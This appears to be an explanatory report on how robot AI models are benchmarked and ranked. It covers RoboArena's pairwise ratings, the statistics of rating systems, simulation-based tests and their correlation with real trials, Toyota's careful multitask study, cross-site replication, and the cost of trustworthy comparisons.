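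Open tests are better for finding promising models that an evaluator would otherwise miss. A closed test run by someone with no stake in the result is safer for choosing among the few that do best.

### What independence cannot fix

Even an impartial evaluator can rank models wrongly by chance. If two models each succeed half the time and get 20 trials each, their measured success rates will differ by at least 15 percentage points in about 43% of comparisons.

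Small leads can also attract a lot of attention. On 3 June, Spirit AI announced that Spirit v1.6 had overtaken Cosmos3-Nano-Policy on RoboArena, by 1,924 points to 1,881. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Spirit AI announced a $222 million funding round the same day. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, asked whether a new "tech war" was brewing.

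If RoboArena's points work like chess ratings, Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead over NVIDIA's model means it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Reliably detecting an advantage that small would take about 500 direct comparisons. RoboArena's original study had 612 comparisons in total, spread over 21 possible pairs of models. Indirect comparisons through other models help, but a model with few results could easily gain or lose 43 points by luck.

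More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't remove bias. A developer who abandoned two out of every five losing comparisons would still have an inflated rating after 10,000 assignments, and the narrow confidence interval would make that rating look more trustworthy.

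## Whether other tests and simulation can fill the gaps

An evaluator who can run only 20 trials on each of six tasks may be able to supplement them with other evidence. Other laboratories may have compared the same models, other benchmarks may have ranked them, and a simulator can run thousands of trials without wearing out a robot. But this evidence comes from different robots, tasks and conditions, so the evaluator has to make assumptions about how it relates to the results they want.

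### How RoboArena collects comparisons

RoboArena pools comparisons from many laboratories, all using the same type of robot. It is a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot. The arm stands on a mobile table, so evaluators can wheel it to a new scene. Atreya and colleagues describe a comparison as follows:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two models, which it picks at random and does not name.
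2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction for the robot.
3. One model attempts the task until it finishes or runs out of time. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible, and the other model tries.
4. The evaluator gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.
5. The server adds the result to the ranking and stores the recordings.

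Evaluators regularly preferred one model even when they gave both the same progress score, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Their preferences record differences that the score does not measure. But evaluators decide for themselves what counts as better, so two of them could watch the same pair of trials and choose differently.

The original study made 612 paired comparisons among seven models at seven universities. After each comparison, the evaluator ran the other five models on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 trials. The study ranked the models by their average progress scores across these trials and used that ranking as its reference. The conventional test used 17 tasks and 44 trials per model, and matched the reference less well than RoboArena did. About 100 paired comparisons were enough for RoboArena to match it well, an average of fewer than five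 for each of the 21 possible pairs.

This check somewhat favours RoboArena. The two trials in each comparison also count towards the reference, so two sevenths of the reference comes from the same trials as RoboArena's ranking. The conventional test shared no trials with the reference. A fairer check would split the tasks in half, rank the models on one half and build the reference from the other.

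RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 sessions in the July 2026 release that Claru lists, about six times as many comparisons as in the original study. These sessions average 2.8 trials each, which makes sense if the release includes the original 612 sessions with seven trials each, because the other 3,271 would then have almost exactly two. But the number of possible pairs rises quickly as models join. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if they shared 3,883 comparisons evenly, each pair would have about 20, compared with 29 in the original study.

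### From preferences to ratings

With so few meetings per pair, a ranking has to use indirect evidence, such as how two models did against the same rivals. The *Bradley-Terry model* does this by giving each robot model a single strength, s. It assumes that the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths:

odds = s(A) ÷ s(B)

Odds of 3 to 1 mean three wins for every loss, so A would win 75% of the time. Because the odds are ratios, they multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then

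s(A) ÷ s(C) = 3 × 2 = 6

and A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if they have never met.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale on which people can add and subtract. On the scale used in chess, a model's rating is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so

odds = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400)

Odds of 3 to 1 then correspond to a difference of 191 points, 2 to 1 to 120 points, and 6 to 1 to 311 points. The constant doesn't affect the odds. Arena multiplies its strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation".

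Real results rarely fit a chain perfectly, so a computer searches for the model strengths that make all the recorded results most likely. With these strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For example, if A beat B in 30 of 40 comparisons, B beat C in 20 of 30, and A and C each won 10 against each other, the predicted totals are 40 wins for A, 30 for B and 20 for C.

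| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 65% |
| B against C | 67% | 54% |
| A against C | 50% | 69% |

The fitted model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, although they tied over their 20 comparisons. That prediction is reasonable if C was lucky. But C may be as good as A on the kind of task used in those comparisons, and a single strength score per robot model can't represent that, however many comparisons the evaluators add.

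Atreya and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model also assumes every comparison takes place under the same conditions, whereas RoboArena's evaluators deliberately choose different tasks. They therefore developed a version that sorts comparisons into several types of task. Each type has its own difficulty, and each robot model can be better or worse at it than its overall strength suggests. The chance that model A beats model B is the chance that A does well multiplied by the chance that B does badly, averaged over the types.

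Suppose model A does well in 80% of trials on one type of task and model B in 50%. A should win 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of comparisons and B 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, while the other half show no clear difference. If A does well in 10% of trials on a harder type of task and B in 2%, about 88% of comparisons show no clear difference. An evaluator's preference in a comparison with no clear difference may mean very little.

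This version matched the reference ranking better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The computer infers the types from the preferences alone, so nobody has to label the tasks, but the researchers still have to choose the number of types.

Ratings are also less reliable when some models have far fewer comparisons than others. According to the University of Michigan (2025), researchers tested several rating systems on crowdsourced comparisons of AI models and checked each ranking against results they had held back. Bradley-Terry ratings could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven, as they are in RoboArena whenever a new model is added.

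For two closely matched models, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their ratings is about 680 ÷ √n points after n direct comparisons, or about 150 points after 20 comparisons and 68 after 100. Comparisons with other models reduce the margin, but confirming a lead of 20 or 30 points still takes a lot of data. The calculation also counts every recorded preference as genuine, so it can't correct for manipulation of the kind that RoboArena's maintainers reported in June.

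Choosing pairs more carefully could reduce the number of trials needed. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system for ranking language models at games that gives more matches to pairs whose order is still unclear. It needed 61.7% fewer matches. RoboArena's original server chose pairs at random. Robot trials are slow, so even a much smaller reduction would help.

### One index for many benchmarks

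Playground's Robot Intelligence Index combines whole benchmarks, using a scale like the one in chess. Playground explains that a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2,051 and π0 had about 1,250, a gap of about 801 points:

10^(801 ÷ 400) ≈ 100

The index therefore puts the odds at about 100 to 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra would get the higher score if both models took the same benchmark. (Playground's chart has 104 to 1, presumably because 1,250 is a rounded figure.)

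The odds depend on how consistently one model outscores another, so they don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is 100 times as capable. A small lead can be very consistent in a large test, and the ratings alone can't distinguish it from a huge one. A model with a true success rate of 30% would outscore one with 28% at odds of about 100 to 1 if each had 5,600 trials. A model with a rate of 90% would outscore one with 5% at even longer odds after a dozen trials each.

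Very probably, no one has observed odds of 100 to 1 directly, since that would take about 100 benchmarks with results for both models. The figure must come largely from chains of comparisons through intermediate models. For example, three steps at 4.6 to 1 multiply to about 100 to 1. If the true odds at each step were 3.6 to 1, the total would be only 47 to 1, so modest errors in the steps can greatly change the result.

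Such chains need models that appear in more than one benchmark. The simulated humanoid test by Artificial Analysis covers only language models, while PhAIL covers only models built for robots. If these were the only two tests, adding 500 points to every language model's rating would not change how well the ratings fit the results. A test that includes both kinds of model, such as RoboColiseum, determines the rating gap between the two groups.

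A comparison across two benchmarks is fragile if it relies on a single shared model. If that model were π0.5, and the team behind the second benchmark had fine-tuned it badly, every model that beat it there would look too strong compared with the models on the first benchmark. Running more trials would make the result look more precise without correcting this error.

A rating based on one benchmark is even less useful, because it is just that benchmark's result converted to the index's scale. Playground marks such ratings, including GPT-6.2 Sol's, with hollow points in its chart. If the one benchmark happens to suit coding agents, there is no other result to correct the rating. Readers would probably learn more about Sol from a modest test on a different robot than from hundreds more trials on the same benchmark.

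An index also has to prevent one large benchmark from dominating. A benchmark with 30 models produces 435 pairs to compare, while one with four models produces six. The 435 pairs come from only 30 scores, so they contain far less information than 435 separate comparisons. Lanctot balances the Bradley-Terry calculation so that games with many matches can't dominate the ranking. A robot index needs a similar adjustment.

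Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes another approach, which the group uses for its general index of AI capabilities. It adapts item response theory, a method that lets schools compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so 10% on a very hard benchmark can count for more than 60% on an easy one. For robots, this would have the advantage of using the scores themselves as well as their order, but it would still need models tested on more than one benchmark.

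### Whether the odds double every five weeks

The leading model's odds of outscoring π0 have risen in steps since September, although Playground's claim that they have doubled every five weeks describes a smooth curve. Playground's published ratings and ratios give the approximate size of each step.

| Leading model | Odds of outscoring π0 |
|---|---|
| Best model in August | about 11 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | about 17 to 1 |
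| Best model before Claude Fable 5.2 | about 21 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, early November | about 50 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 104 to 1 |

The five-week figure averages a slow period and a sudden jump, and the odds never grew at that rate for long. The odds double with every 120 points. Between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top rating rose by only 36 points in more than nine weeks. At that rate, the odds would take about seven months to double, longer than the five months that Playground found for the previous two years. The rating then jumped 281 points in eight days, a rate that would double the odds every three and a half days.

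Progress normally appears in steps because developers improve models gradually but release them occasionally. A smooth curve may fairly summarize two years with many releases, but less than three months is too short for one. Playground also reports that models built specifically for robots are still on the slower, two-year trend, so the acceleration so far is in coding agents.

The trend would be even harder to check if it continued. Another year of doubling every five weeks would raise the odds to about 140,000 to 1. Once a new model outscores π0 on every benchmark they share, those results can't show whether the true odds are 1,000 to 1 or a million to 1. Detecting further progress would then require comparisons with stronger models.

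### What RoboLab's simulated trials can show

Simulation can provide more trials than most laboratories could run on real robots. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ran each model ten times on each of 120 tasks, for 1,200 trials per model. The models had trained only on data from real robots, so they could not do well just by having learned the simulator's quirks.

Yang and colleagues warn against using the results to judge single tasks, because ten trials leave a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. They recommend at least 100 trials per task for judging a single task or detecting differences of less than 10 points between models. The totals are much more precise. π0.5 succeeded in 336 of 1,200 trials, or 28.0%, with a margin of about 2.5 points.

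Even that isn't precise enough to separate some neighbours on the current leaderboard. NVIDIA sensibly marks some ties, including three models in seventh place with 479, 475 and 468 successes. But it ranks Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, with 441 successes, above Phoenix, with 413. By the standard formula for sampling error, two equally good models would differ by at least 28 successes in nearly a quarter of such tests. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because every model attempts the same tasks and some tasks are almost always easy or hard.

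These margins apply only to performance in the simulator. To find out whether the ranking holds for real robots, Yang and colleagues compared RoboLab's success rates with RoboArena's ratings. Both put the models in the same order (a rank correlation of 1.00), but only four models had results on both: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma.

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking about 4% of the time. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence about the 21 entries now on the leaderboard. The ordinary correlation, which also takes account of the distances between scores, was 0.68. With four models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about a third of the time. Yang and colleagues reasonably prefer the rank correlation, because success rates and ratings use different scales.

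### Copying real scenes into a simulator

A simulator should predict real results better if it copies the scene where the real robot works. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two- to five-minute video of the scene. Software uses the video to build a copy of the scene from many small coloured disks, and this copy looks realistic from any angle. Another program builds 3D models of the objects from photographs, and a physics simulator handles movement and contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

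Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested four models in both the real scenes and the copies. Each model had 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones per scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with RoboArena's progress scores.

LIBERO, an older, nearly saturated simulated test, did much worse in the same study. Almost all the models succeeded on it 90% to 95% of the time, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

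Jain and colleagues got the PolaRiS result only after training the models further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the models accurately, mainly because the simulated images looked slightly different from real ones. Too much of it also reduced the correlation. In effect, the simulator tests a modified copy of each model, and evaluators can't easily make such a copy of a language model that they can only use through its developer's service.

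*SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a rival simulator, found that most models did poorly in PolaRiS, especially on tasks for which they had been trained on real data. Success rates in SimFoundry were closer to the real ones, but its results for stacking dishes show that a high correlation can still be misleading.

| Model | Success on the real robot | Success in SimFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
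| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88. But π0 and π0.5 tied on the real robot, while the simulator put π0.5 ahead by 30 points. A second common measure of agreement, the *mean maximum rank violation*, is zero here, its best possible value. It measures how far apart two models are in reality when the simulator puts them in the wrong order, so it doesn't count a gap in the simulator between models that tie in reality.

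*RoboDojo* uses simulation for quick feedback and real robots for a final check. Its simulated tasks differ from its real ones, so comparing scores between the two reflects both the simulator's errors and the differences between tasks. Both π0.5 and the human operators succeeded more often on the real tasks. The simulated tasks may therefore be harder, or simulated robots may be harder to control, so a low simulated score needn't mean a low real one.

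The evidence that simulation predicts real results comes from very few models.

| Simulated test | Real results used for comparison | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | RoboArena ratings | 4 | 1.00 by rank, 0.68 by score |
| PolaRiS | Trials in the six original scenes | 4 | 0.9 on average |
| PolaRiS | RoboArena progress scores | 4 | 0.98 |
| SimFoundry, stacking dishes | Trials of the same task | 3 | 0.88 |
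| SimFoundry, storing a marker | Trials of the same task | 3 | 0.92 |

RoboLab and PolaRiS used the same four models, so their results don't independently confirm each other. None of the models in the table is a coding agent. A simulator that accurately predicts how π0 will perform may be much less accurate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which fails in different ways and may benefit if the simulation pauses while the model chooses its next move.

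Simulated tests also cover a limited range of tasks. Jain and colleagues tested rigid objects and write that current simulators still handle soft materials and complicated contact poorly. RoboLab likewise leaves out cloth, cables and bags. Simulation is therefore weakest for some of the tasks that are most tedious to test on real robots, such as folding shirts. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick, cheap estimates during development and say that it does not entirely replace real tests.

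### Close rivals

These correlations, like those across all the models in RoboDojo, come mostly from large differences in ability. In RoboLab, the four models had success rates of 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%. A fairly crude simulator could rank the top two correctly.

Consider six models in three close pairs, and a simulator that gets every close pair the wrong way round.

| Model | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
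|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 82% |
| C | 42% | 40% |
| D | 40% | 42% |
| E | 12% | 10% |
| F | 10% | 12% |

The simulator would be useful to someone deciding whether to test A or E on a real robot, but it would be worse than picking at random for someone choosing between A and B. Many people would still consider the correlations good evidence for the simulator, since the ordinary correlation is 0.998 and the rank correlation is 0.83.

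The RoboColiseum results that 新智元 reported present such a choice, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 0.29 points. Even if RoboColiseum agrees with real-robot results as well as its makers reported, a correlation across all its models can't show whether such a small lead would hold on real robots. Only real-robot trials of those two models could show that, and detecting a difference of that size would take hundreds of thousands of trials.

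More simulated trials don't solve this problem, because a simulator can affect two models differently. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, simulation reduced π0's success rate by 66 points and π0.5's by 36, which shifted the comparison between them by 30 points. Running more trials would measure the simulated difference more precisely but wouldn't correct that error.

### Using a few real trials to correct a simulation

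An evaluator can correct errors of this kind by running some of the simulated scenes on a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a method called SureSim. The evaluator simulates a large number of scenes, picks a small number of them at random, and runs those on the robot too. The estimate of the real score is

average simulated score in all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the scenes with both

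Suppose the evaluator simulates 760 scenes and gets an average score of 50%. In the 60 scenes that the evaluator also runs on the robot, the real average is 62% and the simulated average is 48%. The estimate is

50 + (62 − 48) = 64%

The simulator's average is 14 points too low in those 60 scenes, so the method adds 14 points to the simulator's overall average. The result is slightly higher than the 62% from the real trials alone because the 60 scenes seem to have been a little harder than average.

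The method works even if the simulator is inaccurate. As long as the evaluator picks the real scenes at random, the correction removes the simulator's average error, whatever its size. The precision of the result depends on how well the simulator predicts which scenes will go well. If the simulator were exactly 14 points too low in every scene, a few real trials would be enough to correct it, but if its errors were large and irregular, the corrected result would be as uncertain as that of an ordinary real test, or worse.

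The mathematics gives a rough threshold. Let σ² be the variance of the real scores from scene to scene, and suppose the simulated scores vary equally. If the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator. The threshold is lower if the simulated scores vary less than the real ones, which is one reason to average several simulated runs per scene. Here ρ is the correlation across scenes for a single model, whereas the 0.9 from PolaRiS is a correlation across models, so it does not show that PolaRiS would meet this threshold.

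The SureSim team tried the method on two models that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. The first had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real objects, each tried from five starting positions, the 90% confidence interval was 18.7 points wide. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced it to 16 points. To match that precision with real trials alone, the team would have needed about a third more of them, which it counts as a saving of over 25%.

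The second model was a fine-tuned π0. In one test, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20% of the real trials. Most of the benefit came from the first 500 extra simulations. In another test, which left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help. The robot did well from the remaining positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that were left.

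Needing 25% fewer real trials helps a laboratory that runs hundreds of them, but it can't make a very small test reliable. Twenty real trials would be about as informative as 27. With 27 trials per model, an evaluator could usually detect a gap of about 40 points, compared with 43 to 48 points for 20 trials.

The method also takes work to set up. The team needed a 3D model of every real object, matched the simulated cameras and background to the laboratory, and adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot model performed as well as possible. Someone comparing two robot models would have to avoid lighting that favored one. They could then apply the same formula to the difference between the models' scores in each scene, so that the real trials would also correct any advantage the simulator gave one model.

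## What a trustworthy comparison would require

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of five robot models is best at kitchen work. The evaluator lists several hundred kitchen jobs, draws 30 at random and prepares 20 starting scenes for each job. Every model attempts every scene once, in random order, and the scorer doesn't know which model is running. That makes 5 × 30 × 20 = 3,000 trials, or 600 for each model.

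This study could support a claim about kitchen work in general, but only for fairly large leads. If one model's lead over another varies by 30 points from task to task, the 95% margin of error on its average lead would be about 13 points. The study would detect a true lead of 18 points about four times in five. For a claim about those 30 tasks alone, the margin would be about 6 points. Comparing all five models involves ten pairs, and correcting for that many comparisons would widen the two margins to about 19 and 8 points.

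### What 3,000 trials would cost

The time a comparison takes depends mostly on the length of each trial. Five minutes, including the reset, is a reasonable estimate for a simple task, since GPT-6 Astra needed 2.5 minutes to put a block in a bowl. Thirty minutes is realistic for slower work. 新智元 reports that Astra averaged 32.5 minutes per task in RoboColiseum's simulated tests of its harness, and the 15 apartment trials in the HomeRobot challenge took about ten hours, or about 40 minutes each.

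| | 5 minutes per trial | 30 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 250 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Working days with six robots, eight hours a day | 5 | 31 |
| Wages at $30 an hour, one person per robot | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| Share of 10,000 robot hours | 2.5% | 15% |

The hourly wage is an assumption, and one person can often watch several robots. If two of the five models were coding agents that cost $5 a trial, their fees would add $6,000.

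Several teams have already run tests of about this size. ArmnetBench had 2,520 trials and RoboArena's original study had 4,284. XDOF can run 480 trials a day, so it could finish 3,000 in about a week. The independent evaluators have mostly run far fewer trials on each model, such as the 120 in Robocurve's November test. O'Shei says RoboColosseum plans to offer 10,000 hours, which would be enough for 40 studies of 3,000 trials at five minutes a trial, or six at thirty minutes.

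Preparation may be harder to fund than the trials. Someone has to find the objects for 30 tasks, then write and test the scoring rules. If the VLAs need 100 demonstrations per task, people also have to record 3,000 demonstrations. Judging by RoboDojo's real tasks, these would contain about 30 hours of robot movement, and recording them would take longer because the scene has to be reset between demonstrations.

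### The Toyota study

The best existing example of a careful comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, with 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. "Large behavior model" is its term for a robot model trained on many tasks. The team wanted to know whether training on many tasks first makes a model better at a particular one. It compared three kinds of model:

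- a *single-task* model, trained from scratch on one task;
- a *pretrained* model, trained on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data;
- a *fine-tuned* model, which started as the pretrained one and then trained further on the test task.

The team tested the models in bundles, running every model once on a scene before moving on to the next. An operator matched the scene to a photograph, ran the models in random order without knowing which was which, and restored the scene after every trial. A change in the lighting would therefore affect all the models about equally. Each model got 50 real trials per task in each set of conditions, such as familiar objects or new ones.

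Operators scored the trials by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, including some from earlier rounds that the paper doesn't report. They disagreed with the operators about success in 2.3% of the trials they checked, and about individual questions 6.25% of the time. Blind scoring makes it unlikely that these mistakes favoured one model, but they are a reason to distrust a lead of one or two points, even over many trials.

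The team compared each pair of models with a sequential test and corrected for the number of pairs on each task, but not for the number of tasks. A few of the differences on single tasks may therefore be due to chance.

The breakdown of the 1,800 real trials shows how quickly careful testing uses them up:

| Comparison | Calculation | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of model on three short tasks, in eight combinations of task and conditions | 3 × 8 × 50 | 1,200 |
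| Single-task and fine-tuned models on five long tasks | 2 × 5 × 50 | 500 |
| Two models fine-tuned on less data, on one long task | 2 × 50 | 100 |

With that effort, the team could distinguish the fine-tuned model from the single-task one in 6 of 13 real comparisons on individual tasks. The fine-tuned model won all six, and it was clearly ahead when the team combined the tasks. On setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on only 15% of the demonstrations made more progress than a single-task model trained on all of them. This is strong evidence that Toyota's pretraining works. But all the models shared one basic design, so the study doesn't show how they compare with π0.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

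It also covers only one trained copy of each model. Training involves chance, so another copy trained on the same data might do better or worse. The Toyota team acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out this variation, because training and testing many copies would be very expensive.

After the tests, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model in simulation. It performed about the same in normal conditions but better when conditions changed. The error probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is, so it doesn't undermine the main finding. A ranking of rival models would be more vulnerable, since a mistake in preparing one of them could easily change the order.

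This was also a developer's own study. Blind testing kept the scorers from favouring a model, but the team chose the tasks and trained the models on both sides of the comparison. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because the team released its results as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026). For the main comparisons, the files list the outcome of each trial but have no column for the starting scene. Anyone running a paired test would have to assume the trials appear in the same order for every model.

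### Repeating a test at another site

Toyota tested some models on robot stations that had supplied none of the models' fine-tuning data, but all the stations were Toyota's. A result is more convincing if another laboratory can rebuild the test and get the same answer. This is difficult partly because even robots of the same type differ slightly, as Atreya and colleagues point out.

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that is easy to copy. The setup costs about $1,050 and uses an SO-101 arm inside a photographer's light box, which keeps the lighting constant. A photo overlay like RoboChallenge's helps new users position the cameras and objects. A calibration step makes the same command produce the same joint angles on different arms.

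The benchmark covered nine models and ten tasks, with 270 trials for each model. Someone with no experience of it then built a second copy elsewhere, and four of the models had 90 trials each on that copy. The tasks described as "changed" had new colours or different instructions.

| Model | Familiar tasks, first site | Familiar tasks, second site | Changed tasks, first site | Changed tasks, second site |
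|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53% | 54% | 39% | 38% |
| π0 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| ACT | 21% | 22% | 8% | 10% |

No average differs by more than three points between the two sites, and the models rank in the same order at both. Across all four models, the overall success rates differ by less than one point, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. This is good evidence that the second site wasn't much easier or harder overall. It is weaker evidence about each model, because the margin on the change in π0.5's success rate on familiar tasks is about 16 points. Huang and colleagues say that measuring how much sites vary would take more laboratories and repeated trials.

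They also showed that a less exact copy can change the results. Moving the wrist camera 2 cm to the left cut π0.5's success rate at folding a towel from 100% to 40%, over 15 trials in each position. ACT's fell from 60% to 40%, which could be chance. A laboratory with a slightly misplaced camera would have reported a tie between two models that were 40 points apart in the original setup.

*UMI-Bench 1.0* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also describes its test in enough detail for another laboratory to rebuild it, but doesn't report results from a second site. The researchers tested the models π0, π0.5 and DreamZero on ten tasks, with 50 trials per task for each model. Operators placed the objects on a board marked with 5 cm squares, and a file recorded the starting scene of every trial.

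Their results suggest that this care is worthwhile. The average progress score was 59.6 in familiar conditions, 53.5 with new objects or combinations of objects, and 45.3 with new positions, layouts or speeds. A laboratory that put familiar objects in slightly different places could therefore get noticeably lower scores. Wang and colleagues plan to release their trial logs, which would help others find such differences.

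### A reference model at every site

Laboratories can check for differences between sites by all testing the same *reference model*. For example, site 1 could test model A and the reference, while site 2 tests model B and the reference.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 35% |
| Model A | 60% | – |
| Model B | – | 55% |

Model A has the higher success rate, but site 2 seems to be harder. A beat the reference by 10 points and B beat it by 20, so B may well be the better model.

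This correction assumes that a harder site affects every model equally. The towel results from Huang and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. If a laboratory with the misplaced camera used π0.5 as its reference, it would conclude that its site lowered success rates by 60 points. It would then correct ACT's 40% to 100%, although ACT succeeded only 60% of the time in the original setup. A reference is therefore better for detecting a problem than for correcting one. Using two quite different references, such as a VLA and a language model, would reveal some cases where a site affects models unequally.

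Comparing models through a reference also takes more trials. The result depends on four measured success rates instead of two, so matching the precision of a direct comparison takes twice as many trials of each model, plus the trials of the reference.

The reference has to stay the same for years, which rules out a model that its developer can change or withdraw. It should also succeed about half the time, since you can't tell whether one site is harder than another if the model always fails. π0 and π0.5 are natural candidates. Both appear in VLA-REPLICA and UMI-Bench, and Playground measures progress relative to π0. However, each benchmark fine-tuned them on its own demonstrations, so the laboratories weren't testing identical copies. Sites would need to share one fine-tuned copy to have a true reference.

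### Minimum evidence for each claim

The table gives the minimum requirements for each of the three strengths of claim. The numbers of trials assume a single comparison between two models and an 80% chance of detecting the stated gap. The figures for specific tasks also assume that the better model succeeds 70% of the time. The figures for a kind of task assume that success rates are near 50% and that one model's lead over the other varies by 30 percentage points from task to task.

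| Requirement | A beats B on these tasks | A beats B on this kind of task | A is more capable in general | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 30 | 30 of each of three kinds | 30 from calculation; three kinds from judgement |
| Choice of tasks | Named before testing | Drawn at random from a written list | Drawn at random for each kind | Random draw assumed by the calculation; the rest from judgement |
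| Trials of each model | 24 for a 40-point gap, 93 for 20 points, 356 for 10 | 600 for an 18-point gap | 600 for each kind of task at each site | Calculation |
| Pairing | Optional | Same scenes for both models | Same scenes for both models | Judgement |
| Number of models | 2 | 2 and a reference | 2 and at least one reference | Judgement |
| Robots | 1 | 2 of the same type | 3 types | Judgement |
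| Sites | 1 | 2 | 3, none run by either developer | Judgement |
| Harness and scoring | Published, with time limits and training | Also fixed before testing | Also a second harness for each language model | Judgement |
| Trial data | Outcome of every trial started | Also the starting scene and video | Also the starting scene and video | Judgement |

A comparison needs many more tasks to detect a smaller lead. Detecting a 10-point lead on one kind of task would take more than 90 tasks, with 20 trials on each.

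The number of sites is based on judgement because a calculation would give more sites than anyone is likely to use. If a model's lead varied by 10 points from site to site, that variation alone would produce a 95% margin of error of 25 points with three sites, 12 with five and 7 with ten. Three sites can reveal a large disagreement, but they can't establish that a small lead would hold in a typical laboratory.

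Testing the broadest claim would take 16,200 trials for two models and one reference if each of the three sites used a different type of robot. Those trials would take 1,350 hours at five minutes each or 8,100 hours at thirty, not counting a second harness. RoboColosseum's planned hours would cover this comparison, but probably only once.

Existing tests come closest to this standard for two older models, π0 and π0.5. On real robots, π0.5 succeeded more often than π0 in ArmnetBench, RoboChallenge, VLA-REPLICA and UMI-Bench, by between 5 and 21 points, and by more than 10 in three of them. The tests used different tasks and training data. All four involved tabletop work and none used randomly drawn tasks, but their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone.

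### When models change faster than studies

A study this large might be out of date by the time it was published. Playground reports that nine of the ten highest-ranked models in its November index had come out in the previous three months. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after less than eleven weeks.

This is a good argument against preparing a new study from scratch for each release, but a weaker one against running the trials, which six robots could finish in one to six weeks. Once the tasks, scenes and scoring rules exist, adding a model takes 600 trials, or 50 to 300 robot hours. The evaluator should also rerun some trials of the reference model, in case a camera has moved since the last test. The tasks will eventually become too easy, or too familiar to developers, so the evaluator would have to replace some of them each year.

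Some findings also remain useful after the models tested are obsolete. Toyota's models are no longer new, but its evidence that pretraining helps still matters to anyone building a robot model.

For a quick answer, an evaluator could compare a new model with the current leader on 20 randomly drawn tasks, with five scenes for each. That is 200 trials across the two models, or 17 to 100 robot hours, which six robots could finish in one to three working days. The study would usually detect a 20-point gap on those tasks, but the gap would have to be about 29 points to show a difference on that kind of task in general. Ten tasks with ten scenes each would take as many trials but support a weaker claim about that kind of task in general. Stopping early, with a method like the one Snyder and colleagues propose, could save more time.

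An even smaller test can identify models that aren't worth testing further. In one of Armnet's automated tests, for example, a two-armed robot has 20 attempts at pressing a green button and then a yellow one. If a model failed all 20, the 95% interval for its success rate would reach only about 16%. An evaluator could reasonably drop it and use the robot hours to test a model that might compete with the leader.
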